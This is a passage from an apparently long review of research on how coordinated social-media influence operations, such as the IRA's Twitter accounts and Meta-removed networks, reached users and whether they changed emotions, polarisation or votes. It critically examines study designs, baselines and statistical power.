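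The paper's best-known result is probably that links between coordinated and ordinary accounts became more common as the coordinated share of a cascade grew, but levelled off once that share reached about half. The researchers conclude that adding more coordinated accounts beyond that point is wasted effort. But as the coordinated share grows, there are also fewer ordinary accounts to link to. If accounts linked at random and a share p of them were coordinated, the share of mixed links would be 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half. Levelling off near that point is therefore weak evidence about tactics.

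### Reach from inside and outside the network

For operations that Twitter itself identified, researchers can separate the engagement an operation gave itself from the engagement it got from everyone else. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Five Myths About Influence Operations* for the seven operations in his study of hostile content. Among posts in the top percentile for reach, the operations' own accounts supplied between 0.10% and 5.31% of that reach, depending on the operation.

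So the most successful posts got most of their reach from accounts outside the operation. Ferrara leaves open whether those accounts belonged to ordinary people, which would mean the operations found a real audience, or were coordinated accounts that Twitter missed.

Internal amplification may still have helped, despite the low percentages. Posts mostly get into the top percentile by reaching outsiders, so the operation's own share of their retweets will tend to be small. A few retweets can also matter if they come early. If 50 of the operation's accounts retweet a post in its first ten minutes and 5,000 outsiders then retweet it, the operation supplied only about 1% of the retweets, but the outsiders might never have seen the post without them.

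In a similar example from the Gaza war, one of the misleading posts that Elmas and colleagues found claimed that Shani Louk, a German-Israeli woman abducted on 7 October, was alive in a hospital in Gaza. She was dead. The coordinated group that promoted the post supplied 44 of its 691 retweets in their data, or about 6%. The researchers do not estimate how many of the other 647 would have happened without the group.

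Most posts by influence operations attract little engagement. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter connected three of them to China and three to Iran. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes, while the most successful tweet got 31,303 engagements. An average over all the tweets would hide both facts. Tweets without likes may still have had readers, but few are likely to have had a large audience.

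Ferrara also tested a popular explanation for why some posts do well. Earlier research had found that ordinary users' tweets spread further when they contain more moral-emotional words, such as words of outrage or disgust. This pattern did not appear in any of the seven operations, and a meaningless placebo also predicted engagement. A placebo could do so if, for example, longer tweets get more retweets. Longer tweets contain more moral-emotional words and more of the letter "e", so a count of either would predict retweets even if readers responded to neither. A researcher who counted only the moral-emotional words would wrongly conclude that the operation had spread by provoking outrage.

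The operations mostly followed scripts instead of adjusting to what worked, according to *Five Myths About Influence Operations*. In the rare cases when they seemed to respond to engagement, their behaviour drifted back towards its usual level, consistent with regression to the mean.

### A network that mostly reacted to itself

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, analysed a complete archive of the posts that X's software had labelled as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Few outside researchers have had such an archive since Twitter became X. The team found 734,173 coordinated accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used wording that several accounts had posted and that at least one of them had posted repeatedly.

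These accounts were crude. Together they posted about 495 million times, but the median account was active for less than two days. The most common text, which translates roughly as "an opportunity to make money", appeared 65.6 million times with different emoji. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts.

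For posts with at least 1,000 reactions, the archive also contained the replies, reposts and quotes. The coordinated accounts had written 116,532 such posts, which drew 486 million reactions. Most of these reactions came from other coordinated accounts, so the total does not show that the network had a huge audience. The reactions also did not spread far, with 99.9% of all reactions within two steps of the original post. On average, the longest chain of reactions to a coordinated post had 1.5 steps, compared with 4.0 for posts by ordinary Chinese-language users.

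The main exception was posts that a language model had labelled as illegal material, which drew about 40.7% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language population. But human coders agreed with that label for only 14 of 45 texts and thought the others were mostly ordinary sexual solicitation. Explicit vocabulary seems to have mattered more than illegality. Posts soliciting sex drew 10.7% of their reactions from outside, compared with 36.2% for posts with explicit adult terms. Both figures are upper limits on the share from ordinary people who don't write in Chinese, because Chinese-language accounts with fewer than 13 posts were counted as outsiders.

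Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims, so this should not be read as a failed attempt to influence the Japanese. The network may have wanted reactions from its own accounts. On 8 November 2024, X began paying users for the engagement their posts received from paying subscribers, and five days later the network's posting surged. About 2.4% of its 207,534 posts with text in this period used words about the payments, seven times the rate among ordinary Chinese-language users. The surge also came two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, but only three of the posts used words specific to the attack, so there is little sign that the network was trying to drown out discussion of it.

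Ichikawa and colleagues think the network was partly inflating its engagement for money, but call their findings about this surge tentative because ordinary Chinese-language accounts also posted far more that day. Their data also over-represent networks of this kind, because a network could push its own post past the threshold of 1,000 reactions. A post that 300 real people answered would have fallen short. The study leaves out accounts that write mainly in Japanese, which a campaign aimed at Japanese voters would presumably use.

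### Users before and after contact with the IRA

Reach measures only whether people passed on or answered a message. Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact*, examined whether people tweeted differently after an IRA account had contacted them. Contact meant that the IRA account had mentioned, replied to or retweeted a user, who may not have noticed. In the Gaza study, contact ran in the opposite direction.

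The IRA accounts had contacted 837,688 people in at least one of these ways. The researchers concentrated on the 15,929 people whom the IRA accounts had contacted in all three ways. They then removed accounts that were inaccessible, looked automated, wrote less than 75% of their tweets in English or had no recorded tweets from before the first contact. This left 4,895 users, whom they divided by number of followers and by whether the user had ever replied to or mentioned an IRA account. The averages below compare the six months before first contact with the six months after. Sentiment runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

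| Followers | Engaged with the IRA | Users | Tweets per month | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | Yes | 578 | 430 → 580 | 0.023 → 0.015 |
| Under 5,000 | No | 1,261 | 366 → 395 | 0.049 → 0.050 |
| 5,000 or more | Yes | 430 | 804 → 993 | 0.022 → 0.019 |
| 5,000 or more | No | 2,626 | 546 → 618 | 0.092 → 0.088 |

All four groups tweeted significantly more after contact. The paper reports increases of 10% to 26%, although the averages in its table give increases of 8% to 35%. Sentiment became significantly more negative in three of the groups, but the largest change was 0.008 on a scale two points wide, which is too small for anyone reading these users' tweets to notice.

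What people tweeted about changed much more. Mentions of Donald Trump's account rose to between 1.8 and 3.5 times their earlier level across the four groups, and mentions of Hillary Clinton's account also rose in every group. But more of the first contacts took place in 2015 than in any other year. Trump announced his candidacy in June 2015, so for many of these users, the months after contact were also when tweeting about him became more common among Americans generally.

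Dutta and colleagues write that their intent "is not to establish causality", and that tweeting, negativity and mentions of the candidates may all have risen generally during the period.

The researchers collected a baseline of 8,023 random users. They generated random account numbers until they found four suitable American users, then collected those users' followers, the followers' followers, and so on until they had more than three million names. They drew 10,000 of these at random and kept the 8,023 who passed the same kinds of checks as the contacted users.

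The random users who served as the baseline had no date of contact, so the researchers could not include them in the before-and-after comparison. Instead, they compared how contacted and random users behaved over the whole of 2014 to 2016, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution. Nearly every comparison showed a significant difference. That would also happen if the contacted users had always tweeted more often and more angrily, and the IRA had changed nothing.

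Giving the random users made-up contact dates would not have solved the problem, because the IRA's accounts mentioned and retweeted people who were already visible and active rather than picking people at random. About 62% of the contacted users in the final sample had at least 5,000 followers, and the least active of the four groups averaged 366 tweets a month before contact.

People like this react more strongly to an election than a random user does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political enthusiast mentions Trump 4 times a month before the election campaign and 12 times a month during it, while a random user goes from 0.2 to 0.6. Both have tripled their mentions, but the difference-in-differences is (12 − 4) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 7.6. The IRA would therefore appear to have caused 7.6 extra mentions a month that the election campaign would have produced anyway.

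The date of contact may not be random either. An IRA account looking for someone to retweet is more likely to find a person who has just started tweeting a lot about politics. If so, first contact would often come after the person's tweeting had already begun to increase. Dutta and colleagues suggest that a better baseline would be users who discussed similar topics but whom the IRA never contacted. Matching users on how quickly their tweeting was already growing would also help.

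Users who engaged with the IRA generally changed more than those who did not. This difference does not by itself show that closer contact has a larger effect, because the researchers sorted people partly by what they did after contact. Someone who goes from 400 tweets a month to 600 has more opportunities to mention an IRA account than someone who stays at 400, so the group that engaged will contain more people whose tweeting rose, whatever the reason.

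### Toxicity after contact with coordinated accounts

Loru and colleagues compared contact with coordinated accounts to contact with other accounts. They turned each non-coordinated user's history into a sequence of interactions (I), meaning tweets by others that the user retweeted, quoted or replied to, and productions (P), meaning tweets the user wrote. If a user wrote a tweet, retweeted two tweets by others and then wrote another, her history is P, I, I, P. They dropped the first P because no interaction came before it, leaving I, I, P. A reply seems to count first as an interaction and then as a production, so some of the "later" tweets are direct answers.

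The researchers kept only sequences of interactions in which either all the accounts were coordinated or none were. They then scored what users wrote next with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and averaged the scores. Each score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic.

| What the user had interacted with | Coordinated accounts only | Other accounts only |
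|---|---|---|
| Any tweets | 0.192 | 0.212 |
| Only toxic tweets (above 0.6) | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| Only non-toxic tweets (below 0.6) | 0.191 | 0.211 |

Users were slightly less toxic after contact with coordinated accounts. After toxic tweets they were slightly more toxic, but the 95% confidence intervals for those two averages (0.220 to 0.250 and 0.221 to 0.236) overlap almost completely. The researchers conclude that coordination plays a minor role, and that a tweet's tone and political slant matter at least as much as whether its author is coordinated.

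I would be cautious about the first result because different people interact with different accounts. The coordinated accounts in this study were mostly party supporters, and the people who retweet party supporters may be politer than the people who argue with journalists. The comparison does not subtract each user's earlier toxicity.

One pattern in the table fits less well with a minor role. After contact with coordinated accounts, users who had interacted with toxic tweets scored 0.045 higher than those who had interacted with non-toxic ones. For contact with other accounts, the gap was only 0.018. The averages can't show whether toxic posts from coordinated accounts provoke people more or attract people who are more toxic to begin with.

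The researchers also calculated, for each hour of the month before the election, the average toxicity of the tweets that non-coordinated users wrote and of the coordinated accounts' tweets that those users had interacted with. They then measured the transfer entropy between the two series, which is how much the past values of one improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past values allow. It was not significant from coordinated accounts to other users (p = 0.31) or in the other direction (p = 0.67).

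The flow from what users interacted with to what they wrote was significant (p = 0.0051) when the analysis included interactions with all accounts. This might mean that coordinated accounts matter less than accounts in general, but a real flow from coordinated accounts would also be harder to detect, because their hourly averages rest on fewer tweets and are noisier. The series for what users wrote also covers all non-coordinated users, so any effect on the few who had contact with coordinated accounts would mostly disappear in the average.

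### Why the results clash

On a quick reading, the Gaza study found that coordinated accounts made people feel worse, Dutta and colleagues found that the IRA made people post more and a little more negatively, and Loru and colleagues found almost no effect. The studies' designs differ so much that all three sets of measurements could be right.

| | Gaza study | Dutta and colleagues | Loru and colleagues |
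|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | Top 5% by similarity | Accounts Twitter tied to the IRA | Heavy retweeters with above-median similarity |
| Who started the contact | The user | The IRA | The user |
| Outcome | 11 emotions | Tweet volume, sentiment, mentions of candidates | Toxicity |
| Time after contact | Up to a week | Six months | The user's next tweets |
| Compares users with themselves earlier | Yes | Yes | No |
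| Compares change with similar users who had no contact | No | No | No |

The studies measured different outcomes, which alone could explain much of their disagreement. "My heart breaks for the children of Gaza" is a very sad tweet but not a toxic one. If contact made people sadder but not ruder, a study of toxicity would miss an effect that the Gaza study would detect.

Even for the same outcome, the result can change direction depending on which posts researchers count. Loru and colleagues scored each user by the average toxicity of their most toxic 10% of posts. Coordinated users scored lower than others when retweets were included (0.427 against 0.466), but higher when only original tweets were counted (0.519 against 0.492). The Gaza study, which used original tweets, also found that coordinated accounts were angrier than organic users. So the two studies disagree less about how coordinated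 accounts write than their abstracts suggest.

Definitions of coordination vary even between studies of the same tweets. Both British election studies compared accounts by what they had retweeted. Loru and colleagues counted 5,438 coordinated users, while Cinelli and colleagues kept only the most similar 1% of pairs and counted 1,192 among the retweeters in their cascades. Loru and colleagues therefore treat thousands of people as possible sources of influence whom Cinelli and colleagues treat as members of the public.

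Coordinated groups also differ from one another. Elmas and colleagues compared their 11 groups with ordinary users on six measures of toxicity, such as insults and threats. Three groups scored significantly higher on all six, including one that promoted accounts linked to Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation. The group that retweeted the Ahmadiyya community had a median overall toxicity score of 0.150, well below the ordinary users' 0.237. Contact with these two groups would be very different treatments, so a study that pools them will get a result that depends on the mix. These figures describe what the coordinated accounts posted, not how anyone wrote after encountering them.

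State operations are just as varied. Identity attacks made up 61% of the hostile IRA posts in Ferrara's sample, while in both Iranian operations more than half of the hostile posts attacked states or their foreign policies. An American whom the IRA insulted for her religion might well react differently from one who read an Iranian account's complaints about Saudi Arabia.

The surrounding events matter even more. The Gaza data span the outbreak of a war. In the month before the British election, by contrast, the hourly toxicity of ordinary users' tweets stayed fairly stable, so a before-and-after comparison would probably have shown little change whether or not coordinated accounts had any influence.

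A finding can disappear when it is compared with a suitable baseline, as the supposed coordination between states did when Pantè and colleagues added ordinary users to the data. None of the three studies of later posts has a baseline that could control for the effect of events.

The British data could have supplied a better baseline. Many of the sequences contain a production both before and after a run of interactions, so the researchers could have calculated how much each user's toxicity changed across the run. They could then have compared the change after contact with coordinated accounts with the change after other contact on the same day. Users would still have chosen whom to retweet, but coordinated accounts would no longer look calming just because the people who retweeted them were always polite.

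## Surveys linked to users' Twitter accounts

Studies of posts infer users' states of mind from what they write, so they provide no information about people who read Twitter without posting. In a linked panel, a polling company asks the same people directly about their state of mind at least twice, and those who agree also give the researchers their Twitter usernames. The researchers then check whether each person had contact with coordinated accounts between two surveys, and compare how much the answers changed among people with and without contact.

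Surveys also record traits that could explain both contact with IRA accounts and angry posts. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) linked survey answers to 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021. People who wrote more hostile political posts tended to be more interested in and knowledgeable about politics. Political interest also predicts contact with IRA accounts, and researchers can use survey answers to compare people who are equally interested in politics.

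The main drawback is that many people refuse to share a username. In a 2022 Brazilian survey described in *A multilevel network approach to revealing patterns of online political selective exposure*, 403 of 1,018 respondents agreed to share theirs, and only 271 of them gave an account the researchers could verify. Some of the other respondents presumably had no Twitter account.

### Partisans and the IRA in late 2017

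*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) to link a survey panel to Twitter accounts. It reused two surveys from an experiment that had paid some people to follow a bot posting the other party's views. In October 2017, the polling company YouGov had interviewed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, and it invited them to a second survey in November. Twitter's public archive left out the real account numbers of most IRA accounts, so the researchers obtained an unhashed (undisguised) list of 4,256 accounts from Twitter.

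The researchers counted deliberate acts, such as liking or retweeting an IRA tweet, as interaction. They also counted following an IRA account or following someone who had mentioned one, though a person could do either without seeing an IRA post.

Two of the six outcomes measured affective polarisation. Respondents rated the opposing party from 0 to 100 (a "feeling thermometer") and said whether they would be unhappy if one of its members married into their family or worked closely with them (a "social distance" scale). Two more measured ideological polarisation, using where respondents placed themselves between liberal and conservative and how they answered ten questions about political issues. The last two came from Twitter data and were the number of political accounts respondents followed and the share of those accounts on their own side.

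The researchers excluded anyone who had interacted with the IRA before the first survey, leaving 44 people whose first interaction came between the surveys and 1,106 who had none. They used a statistical model to predict each person's change from traits such as age, party and interest in the news, and to estimate how much interaction added. They found no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

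Bail and colleagues suggest that the IRA may have failed to polarise people because it mostly reached those who were already polarised. The best predictor of interaction was how one-sided a person's political follows were, ahead of political interest and time on Twitter. Interaction was also rare, making up 0.1% of likes, mentions and retweets among people who had interacted with the IRA.

The same pattern makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who already rates the other party at 3 out of 100 can lower her rating by at most 3 points, so a real increase in her dislike could fail to show up on the scale. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, a study that takes a different approach to the IRA, objects that the estimates are confounded by selection, since the users who saw the content may already have differed from those who didn't. Comparing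 changes instead of levels only partly addresses this objection.

### What 44 people can show

With so few contacted people, the study could have detected only a large effect. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.15 SD

There is an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level only if the true effect is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.43 SD. A true effect of 0.1 SD would be significant only about one time in ten. Surveying thousands more people without contact would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 44 people who had contact.

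The model's control variables would lower this threshold somewhat, to about 0.36 SD if they explained 30% of the variation in people's changes. The threshold is measured in standard deviations of the changes between surveys, which the researchers modelled, and most people's answers change less than they differ from other people's. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys, the changes have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. The threshold of 0.43 SD is then about 5 points on the thermometer, which is still a lot to expect from a month of occasional contact.

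Bail and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran further analyses that included more people who had been in contact with IRA accounts. One restored the people excluded for earlier contact. Another used YouGov surveys from February 2016 to April 2018 to cover a longer period, when the IRA was more active. The table applies the formula above to the main analysis and to the longer period.

| Analysis | With contact | Comparison group | Effect detectable with 80% power |
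|---|---|---|---|
| First contact between the two surveys | 44 | 1,106 | 0.43 SD |
| Longer period, at least one contact | 213 | 1,017 | 0.21 SD |
| Longer period, at least two contacts | 110 | 1,120 | 0.28 SD |
| Longer period, at least three contacts | 67 | 1,163 | 0.35 SD |

None of these analyses found a significant effect either, and the estimates for the longer period leaned slightly towards less polarisation. This is useful evidence against a large effect on ideology. But the only outcome available for the longer period was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, which the researchers suspect is harder to shift than their other measures and which does not measure affective polarisation. The analyses also have less statistical power at higher numbers of contacts, where one would most expect an effect. The comparison groups in the last two rows include people who had one or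 two contacts.

The researchers also could not see whether a respondent's friends had retweeted an IRA account, because Twitter had deleted other users' retweets of IRA posts along with the posts. To allow for this, they tried a synthetic measure of contact, which did not change the results. They also argued that retweets of the IRA were much rarer than mentions.

### IRA posts in Americans' feeds in 2016

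*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found that 75% to 80% of the IRA posts in its respondents' feeds by election day in 2016 had arrived through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts. If this was still true in late 2017, some of the 1,106 people in Bail and colleagues' comparison group probably had IRA posts in their feeds too, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

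Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 people. YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and searched them for tweets by accounts on Twitter's list. This method captures retweets, such as when Trump campaign officials retweeted @TEN_GOP, an IRA account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party.

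Linking surveys to Twitter accounts still measures only potential exposure. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, called the figures a ceiling in an interview, *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023). Someone who follows ten accounts and logs in every day will see all their posts, while someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month will see very few. Researchers can get closer to what people see by asking them to install software. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, participants in February 2023 installed a browser extension that copied the top tweets from their own feeds. Researchers can't use this method to study an operation that has already ended.

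Exposure was concentrated among a few respondents. Respondents' feeds contained 786,634 posts from foreign influence operations, of which 86%, or about 677,000, were Russian. One percent of respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of the Russian posts, or some 32,000 each, about 140 a day. The least exposed 90% received 2% of the Russian posts, or about ten each in eight months. Exposure to news organisations and politicians was much less concentrated. The most exposed 1% of respondents received 24% of the posts by news organisations and 37% of those by politicians.

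In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of IRA posts was zero, so the average of 4 is not typical of respondents.

Eady and colleagues found that 63% of their respondents had at least one IRA post in their feeds. Applying that share to about 51 million American Twitter users, they estimate that 32 million Americans did. If the respondents are typical, most of these people had only a handful of posts, which they may have scrolled past or never loaded. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the heaviest exposure fell mostly on people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

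### Ruling out large effects

Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and their general ideology. They also placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales, and the researchers measured perceived polarisation as the distance between the two candidates' placements. There were 18 outcomes in all. The researchers compared each person's answers in April and October.

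Exposure had close to zero relationship with issue positions (about 0.05 SD) or perceived polarisation (about 0.06 SD). Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither suggested that exposure had increased perceived polarisation.

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too noisy to show one. Equivalence testing tries to separate these possibilities. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, here 0.2 SD in either direction. She then runs two tests, one of whether the effect is below +0.2 and one of whether it is above −0.2. If the data pass both at the 5% level, she can conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.2 SD. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two bounds:

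−0.2 < estimate − 1.645 × SE and estimate + 1.645 × SE < 0.2

An estimate of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.05 would pass, because its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. With a standard error of 0.10, the same estimate would fail, because its interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, although neither result differs significantly from zero. Eady and colleagues' data passed for 17 of the 18 outcomes. With Bail and colleagues' 44 contacted people, even an estimate of exactly zero would fail, because its interval would run from −0.25 to 0.25 before any gain in precision from control variables.

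This makes the 2016 study the stronger of the two, but 0.2 SD is a loose bound. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted television ads on political issues moved people's positions by about 0.01 SD. An IRA effect ten times as large would still be well within the bound.

The association being tested is also an average over people whose feeds contained very different numbers of IRA posts. One version of the analysis compared the roughly 940 people who had at least one IRA post in their feed with everyone who had none. If the posts had shifted the 15 most exposed people by a full standard deviation and nobody else, the average shift among the 940 would be about 0.016 SD. The other version used the logarithm of the number of posts, which gives heavily exposed people more weight but assumes that going from no posts to one has the same effect as going from 99 to 199.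 The researchers acknowledge that heavily exposed people drive their estimates, and that the result might differ if the posts had reached other people.

Selection is less likely to produce a false positive here than in the studies of posts. Strong Republicans who had preferred another candidate in April had plenty of reasons to move towards Trump's positions by October. One would expect this to make IRA exposure look effective, but it did not. Selection could hide a real effect only if it pushed in the opposite direction, which could happen if the people with the most exposure had already moved as far as the scales allowed.

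The voting results have this weakness. The main measure scored a respondent +1 if she had preferred Clinton in April and voted for Trump, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if her vote matched her earlier preference. Someone who already preferred Trump could therefore never score +1. Strong Republicans had by far the most IRA posts in their feeds. If the posts persuaded a Trump supporter to vote instead of staying at home, she would score 0.

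Eady and colleagues used their model to estimate that the observed exposure had changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The upper end is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, although Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. The researchers stress that they cannot confidently call any of these relationships causal. The results make a large shift in votes through Twitter unlikely, but a national sample of this size cannot show what happened in a very close state.

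They also don't show whether the IRA made Americans dislike each other more, because perceived polarisation is not the same as affective polarisation. Only Bail and colleagues' study measured affective polarisation, so the evidence on that question comes from the 44 people in it who had contact with IRA accounts. Neither study asked how people felt after seeing the posts.

### Actual views on Facebook and Instagram

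*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a newer linked panel with records of what appeared on people's screens, rather than potential exposure. The researchers worked with Meta, which counted a Facebook post as viewed if it was visible for more than a quarter of a second. They studied 49 networks of accounts that Meta had removed for deceiving people about who ran them.

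Views were also concentrated on Facebook, where 1% of active American adults accounted for 55% of them, and on Instagram, where 1% accounted for 96%. The concentration on Twitter is therefore unlikely to result only from counting posts that people never saw.

The researchers could also link the survey answers of 72,962 volunteers to their activity. Only two networks had reached at least 500 of these volunteers in the weeks before the election, and both were run to make money. One, from Kosovo, had taken over a comedy page and posted memes and links to copied Fox News articles. The other, from North Macedonia, sent people to websites full of advertising and articles copied from right-leaning outlets.

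Before any adjustment, people who had seen the North Macedonian network's posts scored 1.18 points (about 1 SD) lower than others on an index of belief in the legitimacy of the 2020 election. The researchers then reweighted the people who had not seen the posts so that, on average, they matched those who had on age, ideology, voting history, trust in the media, earlier online behaviour and other traits. The gap shrank to 0.04 points and was no longer statistically significant. For the Kosovan network, it shrank from 0.29 points to almost nothing.

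About 97% of the first gap disappeared once the researchers compared similar people and dropped those with missing answers, who made up about 40% of the exposed group. Studies of posts that lack such information about users cannot make this correction. But the adjustment does not prove that the network caused the remaining 0.04-point gap, or that it had no larger effect. Appel and colleagues warn against both conclusions because they controlled only for traits they had measured.

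*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* also examined people who had clicked on, liked, shared or otherwise engaged with the posts. Of the 12 adjusted associations, two were significant, both for engagement. People who engaged with the Kosovan network later clicked on more partisan news. Those who engaged with the North Macedonian network believed slightly more in the election's legitimacy, judging by the sign of the coefficient, although the supplement describes this as diminished belief. An unmeasured trait about as influential as some of those in the model could have produced either result.

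The volunteers had also answered questions about their emotions and their feelings towards each party before the exposure. The researchers used these answers as control variables. Their three outcomes were belief in the election's legitimacy, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and clicks on partisan news. Even the largest linked panel therefore gives no estimate of how deceptive networks affect emotions or affective polarisation.

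### Effects beyond the feed

All three panels could miss some effects of an operation. American news organisations quoted IRA tweets as the reactions of real Americans, and people who read those articles count as unexposed if no IRA post reached their feeds. Tucker accepts that a post could have mattered this way, but adds that one would have to weigh a single news story against all the others people saw during the campaign.

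An operation can also have second-order effects through the public's reaction to discovering it. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's greatest success may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. Years of hearing that Russia had swung the 2016 election may have made it easier for people to believe that the 2020 election was stolen. Tucker told Hendrix that this was speculation, and that he did not think the Russians had planned to get caught.

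Comparing exposed with unexposed users cannot test whether news of the IRA's activities reduced trust in elections, because that news reached people whether or not the IRA's posts had ever appeared in their feeds. If both groups lost the same amount of trust, the comparison would show no effect.

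## Natural and randomised experiments on exposure

In the studies of posts and the survey panels, users mostly chose whom to follow and what to retweet, and collecting more data does not correct for this. Suppose contact with coordinated accounts has no effect on anger, but people who had contact would have become 0.05 SD angrier than everyone else anyway. A researcher would estimate an effect of about 0.05 SD whether she had 1,000 or 100,000 people in each group, but her margin of error would fall from 0.09 to 0.009. She would confidently report a nonexistent effect from the larger sample, whereas with the smaller one she would rightly stay unsure.

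If a researcher could toss a coin to decide which users had contact with the campaign, the groups would otherwise differ only by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, her estimate would still be uncertain by 0.09 SD, but it would centre on the true effect, and a larger sample would bring it closer.

In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of random assignment. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rain changed the emotional content of people's status messages and of messages by their friends in other cities where it was not raining. Shared tastes cannot easily explain why both sets of messages changed, because friends' tastes do not affect when it rains. To study an influence operation this way, researchers need an event that changes how much the operation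 posts but affects its audience in no other way.

### Russian public holidays

*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022), by Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Alana Vogel, uses Russian holidays as a possible natural experiment. The IRA's staff worked shifts in an office in St Petersburg, so they probably took public holidays off. Russia has eight federal holidays, such as Victory Day on 9 May, and most of them mean little to Americans. In 2015 a security firm had noticed that hackers it suspected of working for the Russian government seemed to stop on Russian holidays.

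The first stage of such a study estimates how the event affected exposure, or in this case the IRA's output. The researchers counted the English tweets that IRA accounts posted between 9 am and 9 pm Russian time, and adjusted for the day of the week and the time of year. They report that tweeting fell by 35% on holidays, although the fall in their main regression is 41% of the average. In the raw data, the drop was roughly 200 tweets a day. Russian accounts that Twitter released later, and did not specifically attribute to the IRA, showed no holiday pattern.

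The reduced form is the effect of the event, here a Russian holiday, on the final outcome, estimated without using the tweets. The outcome was the price of bets on the 2016 presidential election, which implies a probability of winning. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to American citizens, the Republicans' chance averaged 51.9% between November 2014 and November 2016. Their chance was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays than on the surrounding days, and the Democrats' chance was higher by about the same amount. A smaller market in Iowa showed a similar pattern. American holidays had no detectable effect on the odds. The IRA was trying to help Trump, so one would expect the Republicans' chance to fall on Russian holidays if the IRA's work affected the odds and its staff took those days off.

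Dividing the reduced form by the first stage would give the effect of the tweets themselves:

0.01 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.03

On this calculation, stopping all the IRA's tweets would have moved the odds by about three percentage points. Almond and colleagues mention this figure but decline to treat it as a causal estimate. The division is valid only if holidays affected the odds solely through the tweets they had counted. But the IRA also posted on Facebook and Instagram, and Twitter may have missed some of its accounts. If this other activity also paused on holidays, the three-point figure would include its effect. For example, if half the change in the odds came from Facebook, the true effect of the tweets would be about 1.5 points.

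The reduced form avoids this problem because it measures the effect of the IRA having a day off, whichever platforms its staff would have used. It requires only the weaker assumption that Russian holidays don't affect American betting odds in any other way.

### An estimate from fifteen holidays

The betting result comes from only 15 holidays. The researchers compared each one with the ten days on either side, giving 315 observations. Some of these periods overlap because 1 May and 9 May are both Russian holidays, so the data contain fewer than 315 separate days.

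With only 15 holidays, unrelated news can make a large difference. If it moved the odds by five points on one holiday, the average would shift by a third of a point, or about a third of the reported effect. Several of the holidays in 2016 coincided with major American news. On 12 June, Russia Day, a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Republicans voted in Nevada on 23 February and in Michigan on 8 March, both Russian holidays. The researchers calculated their standard errors by resampling the 15 holidays, which allows for differences between them but cannot correct for a coincidence that affected several at once.

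The size of the effect is also surprising. Twitter users posted hundreds of millions of tweets a day, and the IRA's holiday removed about 200. Even in the last month of the campaign, the typical feed that Eady and colleagues studied contained no IRA posts. Yet betting prices would have had to fall within a day and then recover, a pattern that a gradual shift in opinion over months of exposure would not produce. If the result is real, the tweets may have reached traders indirectly, for example through journalists or campaign officials who repeated them.

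Betting odds also measure what traders expect, not what voters think. In a close race, a change of much less than one percentage point in the expected vote can move a candidate's chance of winning by a full point.

A placebo test would help distinguish an effect of the IRA from a coincidence of dates. The Iowa market also took bets on the 2012 election, before the IRA had begun its English-language work in earnest. If Republican odds had dipped on Russian holidays then too, the IRA could hardly have caused the dips. Almond and colleagues examined early bets on the 2020 election and found no detectable effect, but those data covered only eight holidays, all years before the vote.

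### The average mood of Twitter

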